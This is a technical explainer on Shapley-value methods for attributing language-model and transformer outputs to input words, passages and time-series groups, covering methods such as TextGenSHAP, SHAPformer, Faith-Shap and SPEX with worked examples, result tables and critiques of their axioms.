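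In these orders, all the words of a passage arrive consecutively, so no coalition contains half of one passage and half of another. Ordinary Shapley values also average over orders that mix words from different passages. Averaging over only the hierarchical orders gives Owen values, or Owen-Winter values when there are more than two levels. These still satisfy completeness, but symmetry can fail between words in different passages. For example, in the earlier game whose value is 1 only if a, b and c are all present, grouping a with b gives them 1/4 each and c 1/2, although the three are interchangeable in the game.

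The threshold can also make the method miss a fact that appears several times. Suppose five passages each contain the answer, and any one of them is enough for the model to give it. Only the first of the five to be added changes the output, so averaging over all orderings gives each passage a value of 1/5. With a threshold of 30%, one of the settings Enouen and colleagues tested, the method would not look inside any of the five.

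TextGenSHAP also departs from the Shapley value by counting only increases in an answer's probability. Enouen and colleagues treat words as voters who elect an answer. A word or passage gets one credit for an answer whenever adding it makes the model switch to that answer, but loses no credit when adding it makes the model abandon the answer. If an answer appears with the first passage, disappears with the second and returns with the third, the first and third passages get one credit each, even though the answer's probability rises only from 0 to 1 overall. Completeness therefore holds only if adding text never makes the model abandon the answer.

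To save more time, TextGenSHAP keeps a tree of the answers that earlier coalitions produced. For each new coalition, a single run of the decoder checks whether the model would give one of these answers. The model generates text token by token only when the check fails. The answers are the same as in ordinary generation, so the values don't change. The table shows the time per explanation for ten passages and 100 sampled orders, with the higher thresholds.

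| Method | T5-large | T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation sampling over tokens | 12.3 hours | 20.3 hours |
| Passages, then sentences, then words | 49 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| The same, with the tree of earlier answers | 10 minutes | 1.1 hours |

For the larger model, most of the saving comes from the hierarchy, the step that changes the values. Even with the tree, that model needed 4.2 hours at the lower thresholds. Explanations that stop at the passage level are much faster to compute. The FiD model encodes each passage separately, so the software can encode the passages once and reuse the results for all coalitions. This cut the time from 5.25 minutes to 8.5 seconds.

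Enouen and colleagues tested the scores by using them to reorder passages from a search system and measuring how many relevant passages came near the top. On the Natural Questions dataset, recall rose from 84.2 to 88.5, but ranking by the model's attention did almost as well, at 88.4. On another dataset, MIRACL, recall fell from 80.2 to 77.3. Enouen and colleagues attribute the fall to missing labels, since human annotators had judged only ten passages per question. They then had T5-XXL answer each question from the passages already marked relevant, and counted any passage containing one of those answers as relevant. With these labels, recall rose from 84.5 to 86.4. Their explanation is plausible, but the new labels come from the same family of models as the scores, so they may favor passages that such models tend to use. The test shows whether the scores help with search, but not how close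 they are to Shapley values.

MExGen, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, splits only the most interesting sentences into words or phrases and scores these alongside the remaining whole sentences. Unlike with an Owen value, the words of a split sentence don't have to arrive together. Splitting therefore creates a new game with different players, and the sentence's total can change. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to three language models with seven or eight billion parameters and splits only the top-ranked sentence into words, so a decisive word in the second-ranked sentence would not get its own value.

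MExGen can use Local Shapley, which keeps computation proportional to the number of units by removing only units within a fixed distance of the one it is scoring, and only a few at a time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared it with removing one unit at a time, a regression called C-LIME that also removes only a few units at once, and PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software. They removed the text each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the output score fell. Higher numbers are better within each row, but the scales differ between rows.

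| Task and model | Local Shapley | C-LIME | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD answers, Flan-T5-Large | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

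Local Shapley beat PartitionSHAP every time, though sometimes only barely, and C-LIME did at least as well as Local Shapley in four of the five comparisons. On SQuAD, removing one unit at a time matched Local Shapley with a fraction of the computation. The test probably favors methods that stay close to the full text, because it starts from the full text and removes a small part. A method could do well on this test and still give poor estimates of Shapley values, which also depend on coalitions with most of the text missing.

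### Sliding windows

Naudot and colleagues use a similar shortcut in llmSHAP. The method slides a window of w neighboring players along the input one position at a time and computes exact Shapley values within each window, keeping every player outside it present. It then averages each player's values over the windows that contain that player. A window of one gives the leave-one-out effect, the change from removing a single player from the full input, while a window that covers the whole input gives ordinary Shapley values. With 200 tokens and windows of three, there are 198 windows with 8 subsets each, so the method needs at most 1,584 runs.

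Naudot and colleagues use a four-player game to show which axioms the shortcut breaks. The players are a, b, c and d, in that order. The pairs {a, b} and {b, c} each score 1, all four players together score 2, and every other coalition scores 0. With windows of two, the calculation goes as follows:

- In the window {a, b}, c and d are always present. The score is 2 with both a and b and 0 otherwise, so each gets 1.
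- In the window {b, c}, a and d are always present. The score is again 2 with both players and 0 otherwise, so each gets 1.
- In the window {c, d}, a and b are always present. They score 1 by themselves, 0 with only one of c and d, and 2 with both. The first of c and d to arrive therefore subtracts 1 and the second adds 2, which gives each an average of 0.5.

Averaging over windows gives 1 for a, 1 for b, 0.75 for c and 0.5 for d. The paper's numbers differ because its worked example omits the players outside each window, although its algorithm includes them.

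| Method | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Sliding window, following the algorithm | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.25 |
| Sliding window, as printed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The paper's conclusion holds for both sets of numbers. Completeness fails because neither set sums to 2, and symmetry fails because a and c make the same contribution to every coalition but receive different values. The algorithm gives too much credit here because it attributes the last gain, which requires all four players, to the two members of each window.

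Repetition can cause the opposite error. Suppose a document states a fact twice, in sentences too far apart to share a window. Whenever the method removes one sentence, the other remains, so the answer doesn't change and both sentences get zero. Ordinary Shapley values would split the credit equally between them. Local Shapley has the same weakness when the sentences are farther apart than its radius.

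In Naudot and colleagues' test on lists of symptoms, windows of three agreed with ordinary Shapley values more consistently than leave-one-out effects did, but less consistently than the version with stored scores. The prompts were short, so the test is weak evidence about long documents, where related passages may be far apart.

### Training the model to work with missing inputs

Hertel and colleagues build a transformer, SHAPformer, that can forecast from any subset of its input groups, whereas the methods so far explain an existing model. SHAPformer predicts a week of hourly electricity demand from the previous week's demand, the calendar and the weather. Each of the past seven days of demand is one group, and each other variable, such as temperature, is one group covering both weeks. The real data has 13 groups and therefore 8,192 coalitions, few enough to run the model on all of them.

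During training, each group has a 50% chance of being absent from an example. The software removes a group by blocking attention to it. Evaluating a coalition then takes one run of the model, without a baseline or randomly drawn replacements. Hertel and colleagues treat past demand as one player at the top level and use the Owen value to divide its credit among the seven days. Blocking a past day's demand also hides that day's temperature and other data, which they assume has a negligible effect.

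The SHAPformer paper compares its model with an ordinary transformer of the same design, which it explains in two ways. The Permutation Explainer samples orders of all 2,184 individual values, while the grouped version samples orders of the 13 groups.

| Method | Seconds per explanation, real data | Seconds per explanation, synthetic data | Forecast error, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with Permutation Explainer | 484 | 1,124 | 263.1 MW |
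| Transformer with grouped sampling | 3.54 | 7.84 | 263.1 MW |
| SHAPformer | 0.60 | 21.90 | 265.9 MW |

On the real data, SHAPformer was about 800 times as fast as the Permutation Explainer, but grouping alone accounts for a factor of 137, and the two methods give attributions at different levels of detail. On the synthetic data, where one more variable doubled the number of coalitions and the model was larger, SHAPformer was slower than grouped sampling. Grouped sampling uses only ten random orders, each run forward and backward, so its values are approximate, while SHAPformer's are exact for its own game.

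The extra forecast error of 2.8 MW is small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of more than 9 MW for both models. SHAPformer took roughly 12 to 13 times as long to train as the ordinary transformer, so it makes sense mainly for someone with many forecasts to explain.

As with masked training for text models, training with absent groups moves the values toward the conditional version. Because the training minimizes squared error, the best possible forecast from a set S of groups is the expected demand given those groups, E[Y | X_S = x_S], where Y is the true demand. If the model is also accurate on complete inputs, its output f(x) is close to E[Y | X = x], and therefore

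$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\mid X_S=x_S\big]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$$

The left side is the conditional value function, and the right side is what SHAPformer learns to output. For example, when the hour of day is absent, the model can infer it from the daily rise and fall of past demand. Past demand then gets some of the credit for that information, even if the model relies on the hour itself when it has both.

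The results fit this account. On the real data, SHAPformer attributed the most importance to past demand, while both explanations of the ordinary transformer gave much more weight to the hour and the day of the week. Hertel and colleagues favor SHAPformer's explanation because its values on the synthetic data were closer to the known correct answer, though they understated the effect of the month. But they computed that answer by filling in absent inputs in a way that respects the dependencies in the data, which is close to the conditional approach, so it was likely to agree better with SHAPformer than with methods that ignore those dependencies. They argue that SHAPformer's values are true to both the model and the data. This seems reasonable for SHAPformer, but the values don't explain the ordinary transformer, which may rely on different inputs despite its similar accuracy.

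*Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (Cheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) introduces ShapTST, which adds a second output to a transformer and trains it with a loss like FastSHAP's. A single run then produces both a prediction and an attribution value for every cell. Training sets time steps, variables or cells to zero and encourages the model to make similar predictions with and without them. This probably moves the values toward the conditional version too, although zero is a fixed baseline.

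On four datasets, ShapTST produced explanations 3.5 to 4.7 times as fast as TimeSHAP. The two methods had similar faithfulness scores, such as 0.688 and 0.650 on one dataset and 0.935 and 0.937 on another. ShapTST can handle far more players than SHAPformer because it estimates its values instead of computing them from all coalitions.

Cheng and colleagues also used the attributions to change the model. They added noise to an important variable in a dataset of body movements and penalized the model when that variable's estimated Shapley value was far from zero. Predictions became more stable under strong noise, which suggests that the model relied less on the variable, and that the penalty did more than shrink the attributions. Accuracy was slightly lower when the noise was weak.

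### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Attention weights seem to offer a shortcut because the model already computes them. Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, treats these weights as the capacities of connections between layers. It finds the largest total flow from the input tokens to the output and scores each token's importance by the amount that passes through it.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that the flow through each token is its Shapley value if all the players are tokens in the same layer. In their game, v(S) is the total flow when only the tokens in S may carry any. They reason that tokens in one layer have no connections to each other, so blocking one removes its own flow and leaves the others unchanged. A given token then adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, and this amount is its Shapley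 value. They also claim to prove that leave-one-out effects can't be Shapley values except in degenerate cases, but the two are equal in a game like this one.

Even if the argument were correct, the Shapley values would divide up the total attention flow rather than the model's prediction. Reversing the sign of a classifier's final layer would swap its positive and negative predictions and reverse every attribution of its score, but the attention weights and flows would stay the same. Flows are also never negative, so they can't show that a word like "not" lowers a score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct, though they think it reflects the model's confidence.

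*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) identifies an error in the proof. Tokens in the same layer can share limited capacity in later layers. Suppose two tokens each connect with capacity 0.5 to the same position in the next layer, and only 0.5 can leave that position. Either token alone can send 0.5, but both together can also send only 0.5, so their Shapley values are 0.25 each. The algorithm may instead send all 0.5 through one token and nothing through the other, since this also gives the largest total flow. Two interchangeable tokens would then have different values, which violates symmetry.

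Metzger and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a coalition's score as the sum of its members' flows. In the example, each token gets 0.5, for a total of 1, twice what the network can carry. The flows are the Shapley values of this game by construction, as any list of numbers would be if coalitions were scored by adding them up. Metzger and colleagues themselves call the result trivial and rely on examples to show that the flows are informative.

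SHAPformer uses attention differently in the value function. It blocks attention to control which inputs the model can use, but v(S) is still the forecast. If a day has a large attention flow that later layers don't use, blocking that day doesn't change the forecast, so the day gets no credit.

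## What one number per token leaves out

KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and related methods all produce one number per player. A text with n tokens has 2^n coalition scores, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes choosing a rule such as Shapley's as choosing how to summarize those scores in n numbers. Most of the information lost in the summary is about how tokens act together.

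### How Shapley values divide joint effects

The uniqueness argument for Shapley's formula split the value function into one piece for each group of players. Game theorists call these pieces Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. In symbols, the dividend of a group T is

$$d(T)=v(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T}d(R)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R)$$

The empty group's dividend is v(∅), and a coalition's score is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes each dividend as an AND relationship, because it counts toward the score only if every member of the group is in the coalition.

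As the uniqueness argument requires, Shapley values divide each dividend equally among the group's members:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) confirms this by substituting the definition of the dividends and collecting terms, which recovers the weights in Shapley's subset formula.

Very different games can therefore have the same Shapley values. Suppose a text has two words, a and b, and scores 0 without them and 2 with both.

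| How the words combine | Score with a alone | Score with b alone | Dividend of the pair | Shapley values | Change if one word is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 1 | −2 |
| Either is enough | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the two Shapley values can't tell whether removing a word would halve the score, reduce it to zero or leave it unchanged. This ambiguity grows with the length of the text. A ten-token text has 1,023 dividends, one for each nonempty group of tokens, but only ten Shapley values.

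The dividends describe v, but they don't always describe the model. In the earlier example of an input and its exact copy, the conditional value function gives each input a dividend of 1/2 and the pair a dividend of −1/2, although the model ignores the copy and so has no interaction. Il Idrissi and colleagues show how this affects a model that does have an interaction, f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. When the inputs are independent and average zero, the Shapley values are x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and x₂ + x₁x₂/2, so each input gets half of the product. When the inputs are correlated, the conditional value function adds terms that come from the correlation. For standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5, the Shapley values at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 are 3.25 and −1.75, where the model's formula would suggest 2 and 0. Il Idrissi and colleagues prefer a value function that removes these extra terms.

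### Can a transformer be additive?

If a model had no interactions, one number per token would describe it completely. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that transformers without position information can't be like this, except in trivial cases. In an additive model, the output is a constant b plus a weight for each token, and the weight may depend on the token's position:

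$$F(t_1,\dots,t_k)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i(t_i)$$

The proof uses a text of k copies of one token. All the copies have the same key, so each receives an attention weight of 1/k. They also have the same value vector, so their weighted average is that vector for any k. The next layer therefore receives the same input at each position regardless of k, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. The transformer's output can't depend on k, but an additive model's output must change whenever a copy with a nonzero weight is added. The only additive models that avoid this contradiction are those whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

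Leemann and colleagues found similar behavior in a four-layer BERT classifier with ordinary position information. The classifier's log odds were 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", and −2.5 for "worst worst". To fit these four results, an additive model has to give "perfect" a weight of 2.5 in first position and 0 in second, and "worst" weights of −2.6 and 0.1. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT's output was 0.0.

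They also trained transformers on artificial texts in which each "perfect" added 1.5 to the log odds. On texts that repeated the word, the transformers' output stayed almost constant, while simple fully connected networks learned the sum fairly well. KernelSHAP attributions for BERT and GPT-2 were above the true 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. Accurate Shapley values should follow this pattern when a model's output doesn't grow with repetition, because the copies share a fixed total. The attributions didn't match the rule that generated the data because the models hadn't learned that rule.

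The theorem covers less than the paper's title suggests, because the proof compares texts of different lengths. Suppose the analyst masks absent tokens instead of deleting them, so that every coalition has the same length n. A transformer can give all positions equal attention and let each token's value vector carry n times its weight, with zero for the mask token. The attention average is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} n\,w(t_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(t_i)$$

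which is an additive model. The theorem therefore matters mainly when the analyst deletes tokens or blocks attention to them, since both methods average over fewer positions. Even then, it rules out additivity across all possible texts, not across the coalitions of one particular text with no repeated tokens.

Real models also have ways to detect length. BERT puts a special classification token at the start of every text, and its share of the attention can fall as the text grows. Position information can also indicate length. Leemann and colleagues reply that later layers would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than a network could memorize. This argument seems too strong, because with equal attention the later layers only have to multiply the average by the length, which doesn't require memorizing individual texts. Their experiments are better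 evidence that transformers tend not to learn sums in practice, although texts consisting only of "perfect" were very unlike the training data.

The theorem also does not show that Shapley values are wrong. The error is in using them to predict the score of every coalition. Leemann and colleagues treat an attribution as an implicit prediction that removing the token will lower the output by that amount. But completeness only requires the attributions to add up to the total change, and the table of two-word games shows that removing a word can change the output by a different amount than its attribution.

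### Two scores per token

To make such predictions, Leemann and colleagues propose a model called SLALOM, which imitates attention. Each token has a value u, its effect when it stands alone, and an importance s, which determines its influence on a text with other tokens:

$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,u(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

The output is a weighted average of the values. If "perfect" and "worst" have equal importance, the prediction for "worst perfect" is the average of 2.5 and −2.6, or −0.05, close to BERT's 0.0. Repeating a word doesn't change the output, as in the proof.

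If a model follows this formula exactly, an analyst can work out both scores from very short texts. Suppose "good" alone scores 2, "the" alone scores 0.5, and the two together score 1.8. The single-word scores are the tokens' values. The weight of "good" in the pair must be (1.8 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5), or about 0.87, so its importance is about 1.9 higher than that of "the". For m different tokens, this takes 2m − 1 runs. The calculation is sensitive to noise, so Leemann and colleagues instead fit the scores to thousands of runs, using either random pairs of tokens or copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted.

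They then deleted up to ten random tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in the output. The version of SLALOM fitted to deletions had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, which traces the output back through the network's layers. KernelSHAP had a larger error than both. The comparison favors SLALOM somewhat, because its training data came from similar small deletions.

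SLALOM has no such advantage when only the ranking of the tokens matters. In a test that inserts the highest-ranked tokens first, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032 on movie reviews, where lower is better. (The paper's caption calls this a deletion test, but its text describes insertion.) In the deletion test on the same reviews, where higher is better, SLALOM scored 0.866 and SHAP scored 0.868. On restaurant reviews, SHAP scored 0.854 and the better version of SLALOM scored 0.801.

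One reason may be how the paper combines the two scores into a ranking. Leemann and colleagues rank tokens by u × eˢ, which they present as proportional to the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence. But they derive that effect as α(u − F), where F is the output for the whole text, so the two agree only if F is zero. In a review with log odds of 3, a mildly positive word with a value of 1 pulls the average down, yet u × eˢ counts it as support for the positive prediction.

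SLALOM also can't represent negation. Its output is a weighted average of token values, so it always lies between the smallest and largest value. If "not" scores −1 alone and "good" scores 2, SLALOM can't give "not good" a score of −2. One token can change another's weight but not its value. To capture how one word changes another's meaning, an explanation has to assign scores to groups of words.

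### Giving credit to groups

The Harsanyi dividends already assign credit to groups of words, but a long text has too many dividends to compute or read. An interaction index limits the groups to a maximum size ℓ. With ℓ = 2, for example, it gives credit only to single words and pairs, and has to distribute the effects of larger groups among them.

The Shapley axioms no longer determine a single way to do this, because several indices satisfy natural extensions of all four, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Faith-Shap*. The older Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single players and adds scores for groups. The single values already sum to the whole change in the score, so completeness fails unless the group scores sum to zero. Shapley-Taylor is complete, but it credits a single player only with what that player achieves alone and assigns the effects of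 larger groups to groups of size ℓ, the largest size it scores.

Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. With the same weights, and with exact agreement on the empty and full coalitions, it chooses the scores E that best predict every coalition:

$$\min_E\sum_S w(|S|)\Big[v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le\ell}E_T\Big]^2$$

They prove that this index is the only one of the best-fit type that satisfies the four extended axioms. With ℓ = 1 it gives the ordinary Shapley values, and if no group larger than ℓ has a nonzero dividend, it gives the dividends themselves.

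The Faith-Shap paper describes a task for 11 people. One person alone achieves nothing. In any larger group, each person contributes 1, but each pair loses p through poor cooperation. If p is 0.2, the 55 pairs lose 11 in total, which cancels the 11 that the people contribute. Everyone's Shapley value is then zero, which suggests that nobody matters. Shapley-Taylor with ℓ = 2 also gives zero to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the actual values of 1 and −0.2.

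Faith-Shap can mislead too if important groups are larger than ℓ. In the earlier game, the score is 1 only if a, b and c are all present. With ℓ = 2, Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/2 and each single player −1/6, although no player ever lowers the score. The negative values only offset the credit that the pairs receive when the third player is absent.

The computation required rises quickly with ℓ. A text of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Standard benchmarks for interaction indices cover only up to about 20 inputs.

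### Searching for the interactions that matter

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why pairs matter. Masking "never" turns the model's prediction from positive to negative. SHAP gives "never" and "fails" separate positive attributions, even though both words usually appear in complaints. Suppose each word has a dividend of −1 and the pair has a dividend of 4. Both Shapley values are then −1 + 4/2 = 1, and the reader can't see that the credit comes from the combination. SPEX reports the pair as an interaction.

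To find such groups without checking them all, SPEX uses a Fourier transform, which writes the score as a sum of terms that switch between plus and minus. Each group T has a coefficient F(T), and the sign of its term depends on whether an even or odd number of its words are present:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

This form also shows what Shapley values omit. Kang and colleagues derive that

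$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

so the terms for pairs, and for all other groups of even size, have no influence on any Shapley value. In the three two-word games, each word's own coefficient is always −1/2, while the pair's coefficient is 0, 1/2 or −1/2.

SPEX relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few coefficients are large and most of those belong to small groups. It works as follows:

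1. Draw eight random sets of words. Switching each set on or off, and letting a word change its status whenever a set that contains it is on, produces 2⁸ = 256 masking patterns. Run the model on all of them.
2. Compute the Fourier transform of the 256 scores. Many groups behave identically on these patterns, so each of the 256 results is the sum of many coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain at most one large coefficient.
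3. Identify the group behind each large sum. To do this, repeat the 256 runs with the status of certain words reversed. A term changes sign if the reversed words include an odd number of its members, so reversing "never" changes the sign of the term for "never fails", but reversing both words does not. The series of sign changes over many such reversals identifies the group.
4. Subtract each identified term from the other sums that contain it. This can leave a single large coefficient in a sum that previously had two, so repeat the search until it finds nothing new.

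The smaller coefficients add noise and can corrupt some of the signs in step 3. SPEX therefore chooses the reversals using an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair damaged digital messages, and repeats the procedure with three separate draws of random sets. For a text of 93 to 215 words, SPEX needs 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. The number grows slowly, to about 39,000 runs for 900 words. The method is wasteful for very short texts, since 11 words have only 2,048 coalitions but SPEX would use 16,128 runs.

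Kang and colleagues used R² to measure how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 random coalitions per text. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The additive column gives the higher R² from two methods that fit one number per input to the coalition scores.

| Data and number of inputs | SPEX | Additive fit | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
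| Movie reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Movie reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Movie reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 20% over additive methods on long inputs. The additive column is the more informative comparison because it roughly shows how much of the variation any single number per word could capture, which is about 63% for reviews of 128 to 255 words. SHAP's negative scores are less damaging than they look because, as Kang and colleagues note, Shapley values aim to add up to the full output, not to predict other coalitions. Sampling error probably made the scores worse. Random coalitions also contain only about half of the words, so the test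 mostly measures how models respond to badly damaged text.

In one case, the interactions helped explain a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. When asked a simple question about whether to pull the lever, the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

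Tens of thousands of runs per explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by about a factor of ten by using a second regularity, which is that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the groups formed by removing one word usually do too. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this held for more than 80% of such subgroups on average.

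ProxySPEX runs the model on random coalitions and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. Each small decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and together the trees are good at building large interactions out of smaller ones. An exact algorithm then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees, and about 200 of them are enough to preserve the accuracy. For 100 inputs, the tests used about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, compared with roughly 20,000 for SPEX. ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than an additive fit. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the overall speedup over SPEX was smaller than the reduction in runs, at about three times for a small text model and five times for a larger image-and-text model.

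The trees do badly when a large group matters but its subgroups don't. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made of ten random groups of five inputs and no smaller terms. A secret phrase that triggers a response only when all five of its words are present would be less difficult, because an AND relationship has nonzero Fourier coefficients for all its subgroups. But each coefficient is only 1/32 of the response, and only one random coalition in 32 contains the whole phrase, so a small sample could easily miss it.

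## What the values say about changing the model's input

A positive Shapley value does not imply that deleting the word will lower the score. In "not good film", "good" has a Shapley value of +0.5, but deleting it raises the score from −2 to −1. Its leave-one-out effect, the full score minus the score without the word, is therefore −1.

### One deletion and an average over many

The Shapley value averages over texts with and without "not", while the leave-one-out effect uses only the sentence as written. In Shapley's subset formula for a text of n tokens, adding a token when all the others are present has a weight of 1/n. For a text of 200 tokens, the leave-one-out effect therefore gets 0.5% of the weight in the average, and the rest goes to texts with at least one other token missing.

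The Harsanyi dividends, the pieces of the score that belong to each group of words, show exactly what a single deletion removes:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})=\sum_{T\ni i}d(T)$$

Removing any member of a group removes the group's whole dividend, so the member's leave-one-out effect includes all of it, while its Shapley value includes only its share. For "good", the leave-one-out effect includes all of the −3 from its interaction with "not", and the Shapley value includes half. The two numbers are equal if a word has no interactions and close if its interactions are weak, as with "AI" in the Upstart text (0.51 and 0.55).

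Leave-one-out effects also have a weakness, which is that they can miss the contribution of redundant words. In the earlier two-word game, where either word is enough for a score of 2, both leave-one-out effects are 0, while the Shapley values are 1 each. With ten such words, each would have a Shapley value of 0.2 and a leave-one-out effect of 0. Here the Shapley values better show where the score came from, but the leave-one-out effects still correctly give the result of deleting a single word.

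Neither number predicts how the score will change if another word replaces the original. In the FinBERT example, "strong" received nearly all the credit, yet replacing it with "stable" hardly lowered the score. The attribution compared "strong" with its absence, not with "stable".

### The same attribution with opposite behavior

The case of "good" might be a rare accident. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an attribution alone can't rule such accidents out. They consider how the output responds when one numerical input, such as a heart rate, moves within a small interval around its current value and the other inputs stay fixed. The user has to choose between two possible answers, for example that the output rises with heart rate or that it falls, using only the attributions.

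The theorem has three main conditions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness. It is also linear in a particular sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input receives what its own function would give it.
- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small interval.
- The possible models include functions that follow either of the two answers inside the interval and consist of a few linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size with ReLU units can represent such functions.

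Shapley values meet the first condition if the value function uses a fixed baseline or the marginal distribution. Conditional Shapley values don't meet it when inputs are correlated. In the earlier example of an input and its exact copy, the conditional version gave the copy 1/4 although the model ignored it.

Under these conditions, any rule that looks only at the attributions satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

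In the heart-rate example, specificity is a rule's chance of recognizing a model whose output rises, and sensitivity is its chance of recognizing one whose output falls. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, while always answering "rises" achieves a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. By the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

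The proof works because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's scores at the current input and at the baseline, but does not restrict its scores in between. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 100, the baseline is 60, and four models use heart rate as their only input. Their scores follow straight lines between the values shown.

| Model | 60 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 105 | Shapley value of heart rate |
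|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Peak at 90 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Flat from 90 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dip at 90 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

Heart rate has the same Shapley value in three of the models, but a slightly faster heart rate raises the score of one, lowers the score of another and has no effect on the third. In the last row, the Shapley value is zero although the score is sensitive to heart rate. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behavior and any attribution, some model in the class has both.

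People do draw the kind of conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

The theorem concerns the worst model in a large class, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the sign is wrong on average in a very simple class. These models have one input and the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, they find that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1.

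Take n = 2 and a baseline with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. Completeness gives

$$\phi=f(1)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=(a-1)-0.6a=0.4a-1$$

The attribution is positive only if a is above 2.5, but the slope, 2a − 1, is positive whenever a is above 0.5. The signs therefore disagree for every a between 0.5 and 2.5, which has a probability of about 30%. Even for these simple models, how often they disagree depends heavily on the baseline. The 25% minimum holds when the baseline has a mean of zero, but not for every baseline the proposition allows. If the baseline values lie between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.7 and the same mean square, the signs disagree only about 8% of the time.

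### Tests on trained networks

Training might tend to produce models for which attributions are more helpful than the theorem guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets, covering wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone age, and on three standard image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network.

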